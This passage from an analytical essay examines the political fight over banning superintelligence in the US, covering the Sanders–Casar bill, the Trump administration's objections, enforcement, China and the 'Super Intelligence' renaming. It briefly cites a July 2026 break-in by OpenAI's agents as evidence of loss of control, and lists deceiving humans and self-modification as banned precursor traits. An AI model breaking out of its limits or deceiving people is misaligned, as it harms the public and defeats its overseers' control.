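| AI it would ban | Systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
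| Duration | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Permanent |
| Other advanced AI | No restriction | A pause until a new federal department sets rules, then approval before release |
| Penalties | None | Up to 20 years in prison; a "corporate death penalty" for companies |

The definition is the bill's weakest point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligent if it merely matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Current models already match skilled people at a good many tasks, so a strict official might decide that companies were already selling illegal systems. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these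 include the ability to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. How much room the bill left for them would depend on how the new department interpreted those phrases.

The ban's permanence also departs from what the signatories asked for. It would suit Harari or Moore better than Bengio, who wants a safe route to superintelligence. A later Congress could still repeal a "permanent" ban, so the public would keep some say.

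Sanders's best argument for a law is that AI companies have already accepted the principle of pausing. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised at some point to stop or pause if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards, though his office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, also reports that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. No company wants to stop alone, and a law could stop all the American ones together. It could not stop companies in other countries, although the bill would make an international ban the aim of US policy.

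Some people inside the companies agree with Sanders. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts had backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly, which is only the temporary half of the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach".

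Bannon preferred executive action because he thought Congress would take too long. Congress is slow and had done very little about AI by then, but a president can't do most of what the bill would do. Only Congress can create a cabinet department or a new crime with a 20-year sentence. Executive orders are also easy to undo. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers report their largest training runs to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

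An executive order would also conflict somewhat with the Declaration that Bannon had signed six months earlier. One of its principles is that decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". This principle is probably aimed at governments that impose AI on people, though, not those that restrain it.

Both routes require Trump to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house vote to override his veto. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats won both houses in November, and *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders told the Senate afterwards that he looked forward to working with colleagues on a pause and a ban. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse,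 and he and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

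## The case against a prohibition, and what the Trump administration has done

Even with Democrats about to control Congress, a prohibition would probably need Trump's agreement, and his advisers have argued against limits on AI since he returned to office. Some of their objections are weak, but others would be a problem for any government that tried to make the Statement law.

### What a ban would cost

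The administration's first objection is economic. In an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI would promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". In a later order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he credited that leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of Trump's National Economic Council, as saying that the AI economy was moving much faster than the dot-com economy of the 1990s and that AI assistants would make productive workers "a heck of a lot of money".

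Hassett was talking about assistants that help people do their jobs, which the Statement would not prohibit. But companies build these assistants on large general-purpose models, and a later version of the same kind of model might become a superintelligence. Investors also pay for data centres partly because they hope for something far more valuable than an assistant. If a prohibition removed that hope, funding for ordinary tools would probably fall too.

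A safe superintelligence might also bring large benefits, so each year of delay could lead to lost lives as well as lost money. People who agree about the danger could still reasonably disagree about the delay, depending on how far ahead they look. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 25% risk of a catastrophe that wipes out all its benefits, and that a prohibition would delay it by ten years. Someone who counts the benefits over the next 50 years would lose a fifth of them to the delay, so the ban would have to cut the risk to about 6% to be worthwhile. Over 1,000 years, the delay would remove only 1% of the benefits, and cutting the risk to 24% would be enough. These figures are invented, and they ignore everything else that a catastrophe would destroy, which makes the ban look worse than it should.

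Bannon and Hassett disagree about who gets the money. Axios reports that many of Trump's strongest supporters fear AI and robots will take jobs before the country has time to prepare its workers. Both men could be right, because the workers who become more productive may not be the ones who lose their jobs.

### Whether the danger is real

Other officials played down the danger. Transformer reported that around the time of the Statement, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, and that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" after one of its executives warned about the technology. There is a reasonable argument for Sacks's accusation. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the case for a catastrophe rests on reasoning about systems that don't exist. A company that warns about its own product may also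 hope for rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

That argument was weaker by September 2026. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) described chief executives calling for a slowdown while Trump wanted acceleration. Their call doesn't settle the matter, because leading companies may gain from freezing everyone's position. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a story that companies tell to frighten regulators, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be catastrophic.

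The sceptics also have a consistency problem. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, but he had also said he did not expect even human-level general AI any time soon. If he was right, a narrow prohibition would have forbidden something nobody could do for years, and would have burdened the industry very little. A prohibition is a heavy burden in the near term only if superintelligence is close or the law covers much more than superintelligence.

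Another objection follows from Daron Acemoglu's suspicion that talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. By calling for a ban, the signatories may have helped to advertise the companies' most extravagant promise. Acemoglu made his point in June 2025 and signed the statement in October. These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks superintelligence is mostly hype loses little by prohibiting it, and a company would find it awkward to sell shares on the promise of an illegal product. The more serious worry is that work on superintelligence could take up limited time that politicians might otherwise spend on the harm existing systems do to workers or children.

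### Whether anyone could enforce it

Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI plan before leaving the White House, called the Statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that signing one sentence feels good, but any policy to carry it out would not. In his view, without global coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. A global body strong enough to prevent that would have almost unchecked power, which he considered worse.

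Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. To find out whether a superintelligence could be safe, scientists would probably have to study systems that came close to being one, and a cautious regulator might forbid those systems. Ball's objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to attract people like Ball.

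Max Tegmark replied that campaigners were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander also defended issuing statements of intent before there is a plan. Ball answered, correctly, that child labour is far easier to regulate, because an inspector can check a child's age but nobody can measure in advance whether a training run will produce a superintelligence.

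A workable law would therefore need a substitute that officials can measure. Joe Biden's 2023 order used computing power, with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies can't easily hide that much computing, but the threshold goes out of date as they learn to get better results with less computing. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous system would also catch many harmless ones. A law could instead require tests for dangerous abilities, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, but a system can only be tested once it is at least partly built.

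Ball's fear of a world authority seems exaggerated. The AI safety advocate Siméon Campos pointed out to him that governments already ban many unsafe technologies without giving anyone unchecked power. But most of those technologies mainly endanger the country that permits them. If one country built an uncontrollable superintelligence, other countries' bans would not protect them.

### China

Perrotta reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen leads the accelerationist camp around Trump. Accelerationists say an American ban would hand Beijing the lead. In May 2026, Axios found much the same view inside the White House, where most officials believed America would win by keeping regulation light and knocking down most state AI laws.

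Tegmark appeared on *War Room* on the day of the Statement's launch and answered that there are two races, one to build useful AI tools and one to build superintelligence. He said the United States could keep trying to win the first under a prohibition, but nobody would win the second, because whoever built superintelligence would lose control of it. He added that the Chinese Communist Party would not tolerate a system it could not control, so it had its own reasons to stop Chinese companies from building one.

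Bannon doubted that Beijing was so rational. He wanted to deny China American chips, money and training, and still held that position in September 2026. Curi quotes him telling the Pro-Human Assembly that the country should "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. He added, "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology." At the same event, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI.

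These positions rest on different assumptions:

| | What the United States should do | What this assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Get there first | The winner could control a superintelligence, and China will not stop | Systems become harder to control as they improve |
| Tegmark | Compete on tools and prohibit superintelligence | Nobody could control it, and Beijing understands this | A reliable method of control, or a serious Chinese state project to build it anyway |
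| Bannon | Cut China off, then regulate at home | Chinese companies depend on American technology | They keep up without it |
| Sanders | Agree a pause with Xi | Each side could check that the other had stopped | Either side manages to hide large training runs |

The most important question is whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, building one first brings no advantage, and a Chinese one would be about as bad for China as for America. If whoever builds it first can control it, Tegmark's second race does have a winner, and the accelerationists are right that it matters who that is. Researchers can get some evidence from present systems by testing whether people, helped by weaker AI, reliably catch a stronger system when it misbehaves, and whether this gets harder with each generation. The July 2026 break-in supports Tegmark a little, though OpenAI's agents were far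 from superintelligent and a more careful company might have stopped them.

Tegmark's claim about the Communist Party is weaker. Since 2023, China has required companies to put many public chatbots through a security assessment, which suggests that the government dislikes technology it can't control, but the rules are largely about what chatbots tell people. The party would also have to recognise the danger in time. American executives have strong personal reasons to avoid building something that might kill them, yet some signed a warning in 2023 about extinction from AI and kept developing it. Chinese officials could take the same risk, particularly if they thought the Americans were close to superintelligence.

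The main attraction of Bannon's plan is that it doesn't depend on Beijing's good sense. It could also make it safer for the United States to be cautious, because if export controls put American companies a year ahead, the country could pause for most of a year without falling behind. But the controls would have to work despite smuggling and China's own chipmakers. The Statement's prohibition might also last for decades, and a quarantine could slow China down for only part of that time, so something else would have to stop it after that.

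A treaty could last longer if each side could verify it. Inspectors could start with very large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. They would have much more trouble detecting a company that spread its training over many smaller sites or found a way to use far less computing. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement, pointed to a precedent. He said Xi personally asked for his last meeting with Biden to include an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That was easy to agree to because neither government wanted AI to control its missiles. Giving up superintelligence would be harder because many people in both countries want it.

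Sanders and Bannon are closer on China than they sound. American chips are one of the few things Washington could offer Beijing in return for a pause that inspectors could verify, and threatening to withhold them would give Xi a reason to negotiate. But Bannon would have to be willing to sell the chips in the end, and nothing he has said about the Chinese Communist Party suggests he would.

### A new name for AI

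Two weeks after Bannon said that he would prefer executive action, Trump signed an order changing what the federal government calls AI. The order of 29 September 2026 told every federal agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Trump had raised the idea at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

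The order gives "Super Intelligence" ("SI") the same meaning that US law already gives AI. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces the legal text, which covers any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition is broad enough to include an email spam filter, whereas the statement's signatories use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that nobody has yet built.

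"Superintelligence" and "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI, look slightly different in print but sound the same on the radio or on *War Room*. A voter who hears that Bannon wants to ban superintelligence could easily conclude that he wants to ban ChatGPT. Krishnan's description of the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter was wrong in 2025, but a ban on "Super Intelligence", as the government now uses the term, would be a ban on AI. The change also affects the Statement's condition of public buy-in. If a pollster asks Americans whether they approve of "super intelligence", some will answer about the assistant on their phone, and a company could present their approval as consent to superintelligence in the Statement's sense.

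The order's legal effect is much smaller. Stanciuc notes that it exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and applies only as far as the law allows. Members of Congress can define superintelligence however they like in their own bills, as Sanders and Casar have. But the order gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the current legal one. If Congress adopted a broad definition of "Super Intelligence", anyone who later drafted a prohibition would have to work around it.

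Trump may not have been thinking of the Statement. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's view that he was trying to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". That fits the timing, but he might well have acted on his stated complaint about the word "artificial" anyway.

### The accord and the Force

On the day of the order, Trump also announced an accord with the industry. He posted a document signed by him and by Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes the accord as a nonbinding safety pledge and reports that critics attacked it as self-policing. Trump's side called it "morally binding". *White House unveils 'super intelligence'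 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

A pledge of this kind has some value, because a company that wants to be careful is more likely to act carefully if it knows its rivals have promised the same. But the promise is weakest when a company has most to gain by breaking it, for instance when it thinks it is months away from superintelligence. The May 2026 letter that Bannon signed asked for government approval before release, a much firmer measure. By then, Axios reported, even the officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval.

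In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's leadership suggests that Trump sees AI mainly as a national security issue, which might suit Bannon's views on China but does little for workers. A few days later, Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) reported that Silicon Valley billionaires thought the new name was brilliant and that Trump was calling AI's critics "the enemy".

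No response from Bannon to the order, the accord or the Force has turned up, though he broadcasts daily and may well have given one. His earlier remarks suggest that he would have liked the accord least. Two weeks before it, he accused AI executives of exploiting a crisis. The accord let several of them appear beside the president as the responsible party, and it gave no one the power to stop them.

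### Trump and Xi

Trump's dealings with China moved a little towards Sanders's position. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement.

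This falls far short of a pause. Xi's willingness to talk is evidence against the idea that China would never consider limits, but a government can endorse human control while racing to build something it expects to control. The incident channel may prove more useful than the phrase about guardrails. If the two governments used it to report failures like the July break-in to each other, each would learn something about how advanced the other's companies were and how worried its officials were. No reaction from Bannon to these talks has turned up either, but he could hardly combine his quarantine with close co-operation on AI.

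### The midterms

Bannon predicted that Republicans would lose the midterms because of Trump's support for AI. ABC News' *Inside MAGA's growing fight to stop Trump's AI revolution* (2025) reported the same prediction from Tucker Carlson and Laura Loomer, two other prominent Trump supporters. The Daily Signal's *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'* adds that Bannon believed the policy was hurting Trump with young Americans who worried about jobs. Republicans did lose by wide margins in both houses, but AI was probably not the main cause. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), found that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

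The campaign still went badly for the accelerationists. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had backed Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund that opposes strict AI safeguards. The Daily Signal reports that the fund ran advertisements in Texas and New York after both states passed AI laws. Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians now have less reason to fear the industry's campaign money than they did before November.

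The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, with hearings and subpoenas. Congress could use these to force companies to disclose what they know about their most advanced systems, without needing Trump's signature. A prohibition would almost certainly need his signature, and many Democrats have not endorsed one. A narrower rule, such as compulsory testing before release, has a better chance of becoming law. Democrats could attach it to a defence or spending bill, as supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried to do in 2025, and Trump would have to veto the whole bill to stop it.
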